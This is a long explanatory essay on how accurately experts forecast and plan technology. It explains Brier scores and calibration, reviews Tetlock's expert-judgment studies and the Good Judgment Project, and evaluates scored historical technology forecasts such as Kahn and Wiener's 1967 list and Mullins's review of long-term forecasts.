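# How reliably experts forecast and plan the course of technology

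## Forecasts, plans and how each is scored

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what people will be able to build, when, and at what cost. Governments and firms need some forecasting because a power station, a vaccine programme or a treaty takes years to set up, and somebody has to guess what the world will look like when it is ready. Some specialists go further and call for coordinated oversight, meaning joint action by governments, firms or scientific bodies to steer, limit or supervise a technology. Their case usually assumes that a domain expert, a person with recognised specialist knowledge of the field, can foresee where the technology is going, and that somebody can foresee what intervening would do.

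A person could be good at forecasting but hopeless at planning. An engineer might predict a component's price to within a few per cent but have no idea how a ban would change it, because that depends on how lawyers, smugglers and rival suppliers respond. People who oppose intervention also make predictions, such as "this rule will ruin the industry" or "the market will sort it out", and these should be scored by the same method as the warnings of people who support it.

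### Forecast, plan, conditional forecast

Suppose three officials are discussing how many homes in their country will have a heat pump in 2035. Ines expects 600,000. This is a forecast, her best estimate given everything she knows, including what she thinks the government will do. Her minister announces that there will be a million, and sets aside money for subsidies and for training fitters. This is a plan, because the minister is trying to reach that number. Tomas says there will be a million with the subsidy and 400,000 without it. This is a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if somebody does or does not take a stated action.

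OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a page of an online textbook for business forecasters, makes a similar distinction. It defines a forecast as the most accurate prediction possible with the available information, a goal as what you would like to happen, and planning as working out which actions would make the forecast match the goal. According to the textbook, businesses often confuse the three and set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic.

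The confusion matters once 2035 arrives. If 900,000 homes have heat pumps, Ines's forecast was badly wrong, but the minister nearly met the target. If exactly a million do, that alone is not much evidence of the minister's foresight, because gas prices might have doubled and households might have bought the pumps without any subsidy. To know what the plan achieved, an assessor needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe that directly. A plan does contain ordinary forecasts, such as what a pump will cost in 2030 or how many fitters will finish the training, and an assessor can check those one by one.

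### Calibration and the Brier score

Most useful forecasts come with a probability. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gave a 70% probability will have happened. Judging calibration takes a long record, because a single event cannot show that 70% was the wrong number, whether or not it happened.

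Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau gave an early example in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which tabulates 85 rain forecasts. It rained on only half of the occasions when the forecast chance was 80% or more, and on 29% of those when it was between 40% and 59%. Rain was more frequent when the forecast chance was higher, so the forecasts carried information, but the stated chances were too high in every band except the lowest.

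Forecasts can easily be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Brier proposed a single score that improves both when the probabilities match the observed frequencies and when the forecaster correctly moves towards 0 or 100%. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a forecaster who is always certain and right to 1 for one who is always certain and wrong.

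Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Omar, forecast whether three events will happen: a battery factory opens by December, a drug passes its trial, and a new rocket flies by December. The first two happen, but the third does not.

| Event | Outcome | Ruth's forecast | Ruth's squared gap | Omar's forecast | Omar's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory opens | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
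| Drug passes | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Rocket flies | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Total | | | 0.49 | | 0.82 |
| Brier score (total ÷ 3) | | | 0.163 | | 0.273 |

Count hits and they tie, since each leaned the right way on the factory and the drug and the wrong way on the rocket. Omar's score is much worse because he was nearly sure about the rocket, and that one mistake makes up almost his whole total. (Three events are far too few to conclude that Omar is the worse forecaster. The arithmetic works the same way with three hundred.)

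On average, exaggerating worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose Ruth believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability f. Her expected score is 0.7 × (1 − f)² + 0.3 × f², which simplifies to 0.21 + (f − 0.7)² and is lowest only when she reports 0.7. Rounding up to certainty worsens her expected score from 0.21 to 0.30. Brier wrote that a weatherman who forecasts only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it "is fooling nobody but himself". Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

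His original formula adds up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so for yes-or-no events it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure. Older results can therefore look twice as bad as newer ones that are equally accurate.

### Compared with what?

Ruth's score of 0.163 means little until it is compared with a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. The crudest baseline is to say 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. Ruth beats that, but Omar does not. Brier used a better baseline for rain. The ten forecasts he reported scored 0.19 on his scale, while repeating the climatological average of 20% every time would have scored 0.44. Even someone who knew that it would rain on exactly three of the ten occasions, and said 30% every time, would have scored 0.42. The forecasts therefore showed real skill.

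The natural baselines for technology forecasts are "no change" and "the trend continues" (trend extrapolation). An expert who predicts that a steadily falling price will keep falling adds nothing to trend extrapolation. The baseline has to come from data available at the time of the forecast, because choosing the best-fitting trend afterwards relies on hindsight.

Old forecasting exercises seldom include a baseline for comparison. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them, and the missing baseline was one of his main reasons. Without one, nobody can tell how difficult the questions were, and a forecaster can build an excellent record from statements like "in 10 years, world population will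 be larger than 5 billion". He also pointed out that weather and sports forecasters may well have better Brier scores than people who forecast rare disasters, even if they are no better at forecasting.

Long forecast horizons make the shortage worse. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to, so a forecast with a ten-year horizon takes ten years to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. According to Muehlhauser, when Tetlock published his book on them in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their target dates. Most forecasts in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead. The statistics that a forecast refers to may also change or disappear before it can be scored. For example, someone predicted in 1967 that the United States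 would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers whom Muehlhauser commissioned to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15.

Long-range forecasts also tend to fail or succeed together. Twenty predictions made in the same year about the same later year are all affected by the same wars and recessions, so they provide much less evidence than twenty independent tests would. Success rates for 30-year forecasts are usually based on a small number of forecasts made with the methods of 30 years ago.

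### The branch that nobody sees

Conditional forecasts matter most for oversight, and they are even harder to score. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), a guide from a public forecasting website, gives an example. Users gave a 56% chance that the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025 if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market by March 2024, and a 44% chance if it did not. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true, so if Bing does not reach 5%, the 56% can never be checked against an outcome. A policy-maker would most like to test the 12-point gap between the two forecasts, but no observed outcome corresponds to it.

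With hundreds of such pairs, one can still check whether forecasters are well calibrated on the branches that happened. But the result applies to the other branches only if the cases where people acted resemble the cases where they did not.

Comparing forecasts made with and without a policy often doesn't reveal the policy's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use mask mandates as their example. A sensible forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives may still predict more Covid deaths if the government mandates masks than if it doesn't, because governments are most likely to mandate masks when many people are dying. Both forecasts can be right, but the difference between them isn't the effect of the mandate. Karger and colleagues recommend asking instead what would happen if the policy took effect immediately with all else equal. That is the right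 question, but its answer can rarely be checked.

The predicted difference between the branches may also be smaller than the forecasters' ordinary error. In 2020 Open Philanthropy paid the firm Hypermind to collect forecasts of five American indicators, each conditional on whether Donald Trump won that year's election. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, a staff member's review written once the 2022 figures were in, found that two of the five forecasts beat chance. Forecasters expected between 100,000 and 300,000 total Covid deaths, but the actual figure was about 750,000. That error was roughly 13 times as large as the difference they expected the election to make, so the predicted difference is more likely noise than signal. Five questions asked during a pandemic are weak evidence about conditional forecasting in general, and the reviewer suspected that these questions were badly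 suited to it.

Epidemiologists have probably done the most careful scoring of this kind. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, separate models of "what will happen" from models of "what would happen if". A projection of the second kind can miss because the model was bad or because events departed from the scenario, and the raw error mixes the two. So they first looked for the weeks in which a scenario had stayed close to reality, which were only 31% of the scenario-weeks. On average, an unforeseen variant invalidated a projection's assumptions after 22 weeks. The combined projections' 95% ranges, which should contain the true figure 95% of the time, contained it about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for the typical single model. These projections looked ahead at most a year and could be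 checked against weekly official counts. A conditional forecast about a technology ten years out will rarely have such good conditions for scoring.

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring as a way to deal with the missing branch. Forecasters with strong records work in separate groups, and each tries to predict the other group's median forecast, which the organisers know. In a randomised experiment on questions with checkable answers, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both did better than a control group. The researchers then had superforecasters (people chosen for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) estimate the effects of 13 American policies on Covid deaths. The experiment is encouraging, but it comes from a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and it did not test the method on questions without checkable answers.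 Because the method measures only agreement, two groups with the same blind spot could score well even if both were wrong.

### Warnings that people heed

A self-defeating forecast is a warning that fails to come true because people acted on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid wave is above one half, and distancing always prevents the wave. If the forecast is 80%, the government acts, the wave never comes, and the Brier score is 0.8² = 0.64. If the forecast is 30%, the government does nothing, the wave arrives, and the score is 0.7² = 0.49. No forecast is correct, and the forecaster gets her best score, about 0.25, by forecasting about 50%, which gives the government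 no useful information.

She can avoid this problem by making a conditional forecast, "a wave if you do nothing, no wave if you distance", which is true in this example. But because the government distances, only the second half can be tested. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast "observationally" correct if it is right about the conditions that can arise and "counterfactually" correct if it is right about those that cannot. Had the government distanced for some other reason, a rival who predicted no wave either way would have earned the same score as the forecaster who gave the warning. Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary proper scores can stop rewarding honesty here, even for conditional forecasts. Her forecast influences what the government does, so she may score better by steering it towards whichever option has the more predictable outcome.

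A prediction can prompt advances in technology that help keep it from coming true. Econlib's account of the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote about such predictions in 1936, cites twentieth-century warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation. The warnings helped to spur advances in farm productivity that made such starvation unlikely. They would count as errors if forecasts were scored only as right or wrong.

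Anyone who predicted a catastrophe that didn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it. That defence should count only if there is a record of who acted because of the warning and some independent estimate of what the action did. Opponents of a rule should have to provide the same evidence if they claim that the ruin they predicted never came because frightened regulators softened the rule.

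### How a record can mislead

Vague wording is the most common fault in old technology forecasts. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964, "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988," that doesn't define "reliable." Another from the same year expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could have come true in very different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge, because getting half of a list of predictions right is a poor result if the forecaster was 90% sure of each but a respectable one if the forecaster was 50% sure.

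The choice of questions can distort a forecaster's score as much as the answers can. A forecaster who answers only safe questions will look good, and so will a forecaster the assessor favours, if the assessor drops ambiguous questions and resolves doubtful cases generously. Fixing the questions and the rules for resolving them before anyone knows the outcomes guards against both problems.

Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of anecdotes, with believers listing a few forecasts that look prescient and sceptics listing a few that failed badly. Both kinds are easy to find, and a striking success is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue from a formal model that someone who correctly calls an extreme event is likely to trust intuition over the full evidence, and that such people do worse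 over a wide range of forecasts. For example, someone who predicts a crash every year will be right when one happens. The pair also tested three years of quarterly interest-rate and inflation forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the experts with a big win against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long run. These were short-range economic forecasts, so the result may not carry over fully to inventions, but it is reason enough to ask for the whole record of anyone introduced as the person who saw an invention coming.

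The cases below run from the 1960s to late 2026. Political judgements, old lists of expected inventions, energy costs and the progress of AI mostly test forecasting. America's nuclear power programme, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the semiconductor industry's roadmaps test planning, because in each a government or an industry tried to carry out what it had announced. The restrictions on gene splicing, the treaty to protect the ozone layer and recent efforts to steer AI test intervention. All the cases left good written records and most are famous, so they are not a random sample of technologies, and they exclude any sound forecast that nobody wrote down.

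## Tetlock's studies of expert forecasters

During the Cold War, Philip Tetlock, then 30, was the most junior member of a committee that discussed Soviet intentions and American policy. Renowned experts made confident predictions that contradicted one another, and they hardly changed their views in response to counterarguments, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), a magazine article about his work. Tetlock decided to collect such predictions and score them. He did this for about 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

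### The 2005 study

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, according to the *Journal of Accountancy*. They were highly educated and averaged more than 12 years of experience. He asked them questions inside and outside their own fields, so the same person could be a specialist on one question and an informed outsider (a "dilettante", in his terms) on another.

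Each question had three possible answers, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each one seemed. Collins gives two examples in *Expert Political Judgment*, a set of notes on the book. One was whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The other was whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. An expert who was fairly sure of moderate growth might give these ranges 2, 6 and 2 points. Some accounts of the study report 28,000 predictions and others 82,361 probability estimates, but these are probably the same data, since every prediction consisted of three probabilities. Most of the forecasts looked one, three or five years ahead.

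Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines. The crudest, which he nicknamed the chimp after a chimpanzee throwing darts, gave equal odds to all three answers. He also used simple extrapolation, more complex statistical models, the forecasts of the informed outsiders and, in one comparison, those of psychology undergraduates at Berkeley.

On average the experts did slightly better than chance and slightly worse than extrapolation, as Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner summarised the results in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, part of an online debate in July 2011. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the complex models also beat the experts. Specialists did about as well as outsiders. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, a review for the *New Yorker*, quotes Tetlock's conclusion that leading scholars were no better at reading an emerging situation than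 journalists or "attentive readers of the New York Times". These outsiders were educated professionals, so their results tell us little about the general public. The undergraduates did worse than the experts and worse than chance.

The experts overestimated how likely the status quo was to change, and specialists did this more than outsiders, according to a chapter summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. Perhaps specialists can imagine more ways for a government to fall, which makes a fall seem more likely to them. The experts were also overconfident. About 15% of the events that they gave little or no chance happened anyway, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, which Tetlock later wrote with Gardner.

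### Foxes and hedgehogs

Some experts did much better than others, and their politics did not explain why. Tetlock sorted experts into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's opening chapter, he describes hedgehogs as people who "know one big thing" and apply the same theory to every problem. Foxes "know many little things", draw on several traditions and accept that the evidence may point both ways. The hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing. The average expert did better than random guessing, so the foxes must have too.

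Foxes were also more willing to change their minds. Collins reports that they revised their views by 59% of the amount prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, while hedgehogs revised theirs by only 19%. Tetlock found that people with good judgement tended to lack the tenacity that the media like in a pundit, so hedgehogs are probably better on television. A minister who picks advisers because they are well known could easily end up with the worse forecasters.

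The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs, the experts who rely on one big theory, in the 2011 debate. According to the economist Robin Hanson's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Cochrane thinks they do well at conditional forecasts, such as what a big stimulus would do to GDP. Gardner and Tetlock replied in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the 2005 book or a later symposium on it had already considered each of Cochrane's defences. But Tetlock's scores measured whether experts foresaw events, so they can't show whether one big theory helps in predicting the effect of a policy.

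### Did Tetlock leave out the easy questions?

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but thought it underrated experts. In the blog post *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he pointed to a rule in the book's methodological appendix that every question had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Experts find a question dumb when their field has already settled it, so the rule removed the questions on which experts know most and left the ones on which they disagree. Caplan accepted that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but he denied that Tetlock had shown them to be overconfident about the core findings of their fields.

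Two years later, in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (2007), Caplan argued that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". The second complaint is about the answer options. Tetlock had divided GDP growth into three reasonable bands, so a third on each was a respectable guess. If he had asked instead whether a country's economy would halve, double or do neither within a year, any economist would have put all ten points on "neither" and almost certainly been right, while the chimp would have put two-thirds of its points on absurd outcomes. Caplan also worried that demagogues would use the book to promote the wisdom of ordinary people, although the only laypeople Tetlock tested were undergraduates, who did worse than the chimp.

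Tetlock agrees that people have misused the book. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and that the 2005 results never showed that experts were no better than chimps. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, he objected to people such as the British politician Michael Gove treating the book as a reason to ignore expert opinion on Brexit.

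Tetlock defends choosing questions by difficulty. If the questions are too easy, everybody gets them right and the scores can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. If they are too hard, nobody does better than chance. Drawing questions at random from all the questions that matter would be fairer, but nobody knows how to define that set. He and his colleagues propose that believers and sceptics take turns nominating questions that they expect the other side to get wrong.

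I think Caplan is right that the 2005 scores understate what experts know, and Tetlock is right that a test full of settled questions would be useless for comparing experts. The harder questions are probably the relevant ones for oversight, since governments seldom need forecasts on points everyone already agrees on. A dispute about a new technology usually contains both settled and hard questions. For example, engineers may agree completely on whether a device can work but have no idea who will buy it.

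### The tournaments of 2011 to 2015

Tetlock's next test was much larger. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five research teams competed to forecast the answers to nearly 500 questions. The questions included whether Tunisia's president would go into exile within the next month and whether the gold price would exceed $1,850 on 30 September 2011. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers.

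IARPA wanted each team to beat the plain average of a crowd's forecasts by 20% in the first year, rising to 50% in the fourth. Tetlock, whose team won, said in a class for Edge (2015) that it beat the fourth-year target in the first year and every later year, and that the other teams did not. He attributed their failure to poor management rather than a lack of expertise.

The organisers called the most accurate 2% of their forecasters superforecasters. Many were mathematicians, scientists or software engineers, but they also included a pharmacist and a Pilates instructor. Because people can reach the top 2% by luck, a better test of skill was whether they did well again. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Luck alone would have kept about 2%. Some of that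 consistency may have come from having better teammates, since the organisers put the best performers in teams together.

According to AI Impacts, a middling participant scored about 0.16 on the modern Brier scale, the same as someone who is 80% sure every time and right 80% of the time. The best superforecasters scored about 0.066, roughly the same as someone who is 93% sure every time and right 93% of the time.

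The organisers tested several ways of improving forecasts. They trained some volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from different models and polls, and to watch for overconfidence. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that training improved accuracy by 8 to 12%, and that selecting superforecasters improved it by 25 to 40%. Working in teams also helped, since members could share information and question each other's reasoning.

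Pooling the forecasts improved them further, especially when the organisers pushed the average away from 50%. Tetlock explained why to 80,000 Hours with the example of several advisers who all say that something is 70% likely. If they have all read the same report, the best estimate is still 70%. But if one has satellite pictures, another has an informant and a third has broken a code, the estimate should be higher because each has separate evidence. If three independent pieces of evidence would each move a person from 50% to 70%, together they justify about 93%.

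As Muehlhauser noted, most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. They are good evidence that some people can forecast world politics a few months out, but they offer little evidence about forecasting a technology ten years out. The superforecasters' record on AI, covered in a later section, is a better guide to long-range technology forecasting.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

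Tetlock also asked small groups for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the last of their forecasts came due in 2022. Few people expected to find any skill 25 years out, so he collected these forecasts as a sideline to his main study, and the participants rushed through them at about one country a minute.

Both groups estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change, whether through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock chose things that change slowly, and he left out countries such as Iceland that nobody expected to build a bomb. He counted people as nuclear specialists if they said they had spent much of their career on the subject or, in the 1997 group, had written about it. The first group had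 4 nuclear specialists, and the second had 11, along with 9 border specialists.

Tetlock and colleagues report these Brier scores:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear proliferation** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| "No change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders** | | | |
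| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "No change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The "actual frequency" baseline assigns every country the rate at which the events actually happened, which makes it tough to beat because nobody could have known that rate in advance. The nuclear specialists easily beat both this baseline and the other forecasters in 10- and 25-year forecasts. On borders, the specialists tied with the other forecasters, and both groups beat the baselines.

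India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. In their 25-year forecasts, the specialists had given these three countries, on average, a 71% to 75% chance of getting the bomb, while the other forecasters had given them 51% to 54%. The specialists also gave lower probabilities to most of the countries that never built a bomb, such as Saudi Arabia, at 6% compared with the others' 14%. Their clearest miss was Iran, which they gave a 52% chance.

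*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to three commentators, discusses why expertise improved forecasts of nuclear proliferation but not of border changes. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps when causes are regular, but not so regular that outsiders can see them too. A country needs particular materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for many different local reasons, and few people are experts on Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus at once.

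The evidence for the specialists' advantage is weaker than the table suggests, because it depends on three countries. For example, Tetlock and colleagues calculate that someone who acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. Pakistan was the only country on either list that went nuclear within five years of the question, so the 82% means that 9 of the 11 specialists in 1997 gave Pakistan at least 30%.

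The result also depends on how history went. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as though Iran had built a bomb, and the specialists kept their lead. But they would have lost it on another question if a nuclear weapon had been used in combat. In 1997 they put the chance of that happening within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. None was used by 2007, so the specialists scored better.

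### Kennedy's warning and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time. As a forecast, the warning was badly wrong. By the end of the 1970s six or seven countries had them, depending on whether one counts India, which tested a device in 1974 but said it was for peaceful purposes. By 2023 there were nine.

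But Kennedy expected the spread "unless we are successful" in preventing it, and his government was then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Kennedy's warning could therefore be a self-defeating forecast, one that helped prevent what it predicted.

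There is a reasonable case that the treaty helped. Almost every country joined, including West Germany, Japan and Sweden, which had the industry to build a bomb. Inspections also gave each member some assurance that its neighbours weren't building one in secret, which removed one of the main reasons to start.

Other evidence suggests the treaty can't be the whole explanation. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea joined and then left. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil wound down their programmes before joining later in the 1990s. Countries that had already decided against the bomb had little to lose by signing, so a long list of members doesn't show how many the treaty persuaded.

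Several other things held countries back. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. Tetlock and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Etel Solingen, also mention domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of military force. Kennedy's figure may have been too high from the start, if it was based on the assumption that most countries able to build a bomb would want one.

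The treaty probably explains part of the miss, but this evidence does not show how much. The forecasts from 1988 and 1997 don't help separate the causes, because the treaty, the alliances and the threat of sanctions were all in place by then. The specialists gave Japan a 5% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years and Germany 6%. They correctly expected the restraints to hold, but nobody asked them what would happen if one were removed.

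## Scored lists of long-range technology forecasts

Tetlock asked his experts about governments, economies and borders. Old forecasts about inventions are often too vague to score, but Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, were more specific than most. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Kahn was already famous as a nuclear strategist, and the book made him the leading figure in professional futurism.

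### The hundred innovations of 1967

Thirty-five years later, Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight technologists and futurists to rate every item on the list from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant the prediction hadn't come true yet. Albright averaged the ratings and counted an item as accurate if its average was 2 or lower.

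About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. Among the best rated were "Pervasive business use of computers" and "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers". Among the worst were "Human hibernation for relatively extensive periods (months to years)" and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The pass mark was strict. If seven judges rated an item 2 and the eighth rated it 3, it averaged 2.125 and failed.

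About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, but no other field did better than 50%. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in computing, where capability was already rising and costs were falling in 1967. He advises forecasters to look for similar trends today. If he is right, simple trend extrapolation in 1967 would have produced many of the same correct forecasts.

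Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, accepts Albright's scoring but thinks Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that, for each item, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean either that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true or that they thought most items had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90%.

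Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of how Kahn and Wiener described a shorter list in the same book. They called its 25 "less likely" innovations "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 83%, so they must have given the "very likely" items more than that. But they also wrote that the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, so it is unclear how literally to take their estimates.

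They would have scored badly on either reading. Someone who gives every item a 90% chance when 45% come true gets a Brier score of 0.45. Giving every item a 65% chance lowers the score to 0.29, which is still worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser doesn't conclude whether 45% is a good hit rate, because nobody polled other experts about the same items in 1967.

### Military forecasts for 2020

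Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favourable result. They found five suitable sources from the 1990s that forecast warfare in 2020, including a magazine article, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and an adventure novel by Ralph Peters, a US Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements about ground warfare, leaving out any too vague to judge. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X may be possible if research on Z goes well" became "X will be available".

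Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields. They could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for "half true". A forecast counted as entirely true if someone, anywhere in the world, had built and fully tested the system, offered it for sale or begun using it, even experimentally. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best.

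The average mark was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also report that 66 of the 81 statements (81%) were at least half true, and that 72 (89%) pointed to areas where research had made progress and was still going on. The 89% figure is very generous, because a forecast can count as a success even if nobody has built the weapon it describes.

As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technologies scored higher. Those about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons fired at targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but Kott and Perconti say the reasons for it are "far from obvious".

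Some statements were easy to get right. O'Hanlon predicted that satellites and aircraft like JSTARS, an American radar plane, would track enemy forces, which JSTARS had already done in the 1991 Gulf War. Other statements contradicted each other. Peters expected an electromagnetic gun on a flying gunship, while O'Hanlon expected no electromagnetic guns on any ground or air platform. The 0.76 is therefore an average over people who disagreed, and it doesn't measure how accurate any one of them was.

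Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone on their list predicting them, and they call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. An army may lose a war to a weapon it didn't expect, which is worse than wasting money on one that never works. Albright's study has the same gap, which also matters for oversight because regulators can't prepare for a technology that is missing from every list.

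### Mullins's study of 16 documents

The broadest study is Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from the firm Bryce Space and Technology. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000, 16 of which contained original forecasts. The documents included *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth* and reports by NASA and the United Nations. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead and covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology.

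Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and determined the outcomes of 435. She removed 12 extreme misses, which left 423 for the statistical analysis. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

As a baseline, Mullins calculated that someone who picked dates at random would succeed 21% of the time. The real forecasts succeeded 36% of the time, but the rate varied by method:

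| Forecasting method | Successes | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 38 | 78 | 49% |
| Extending trends described in words | 15 | 36 | 42% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 41 | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 40 | 128 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 58 | 17% |
| Random guess | | | 21% |

(Two other methods had only seven or eight forecasts each, too few to compare.)

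This looks like strong evidence that trends forecast better than experts, but the effect of the method is hard to separate from the effect of the source document. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Half of the successful forecasts from numerical trends came from one NASA document, in which 19 of 28 forecasts were right. The NASA forecasts may have had a better method or easier questions. Forecasting the number of satellites in orbit, for example, is a different task from forecasting a general vaccine.

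Mullins concludes that every method did better than guessing, but the figures don't support this for expert opinion. The experts scored 17%, below the 21% for a random guess, though with only 58 forecasts the difference could easily be luck. Her test checked only whether a method was significantly *worse* than guessing, so a non-significant result for the experts doesn't show that they did better.

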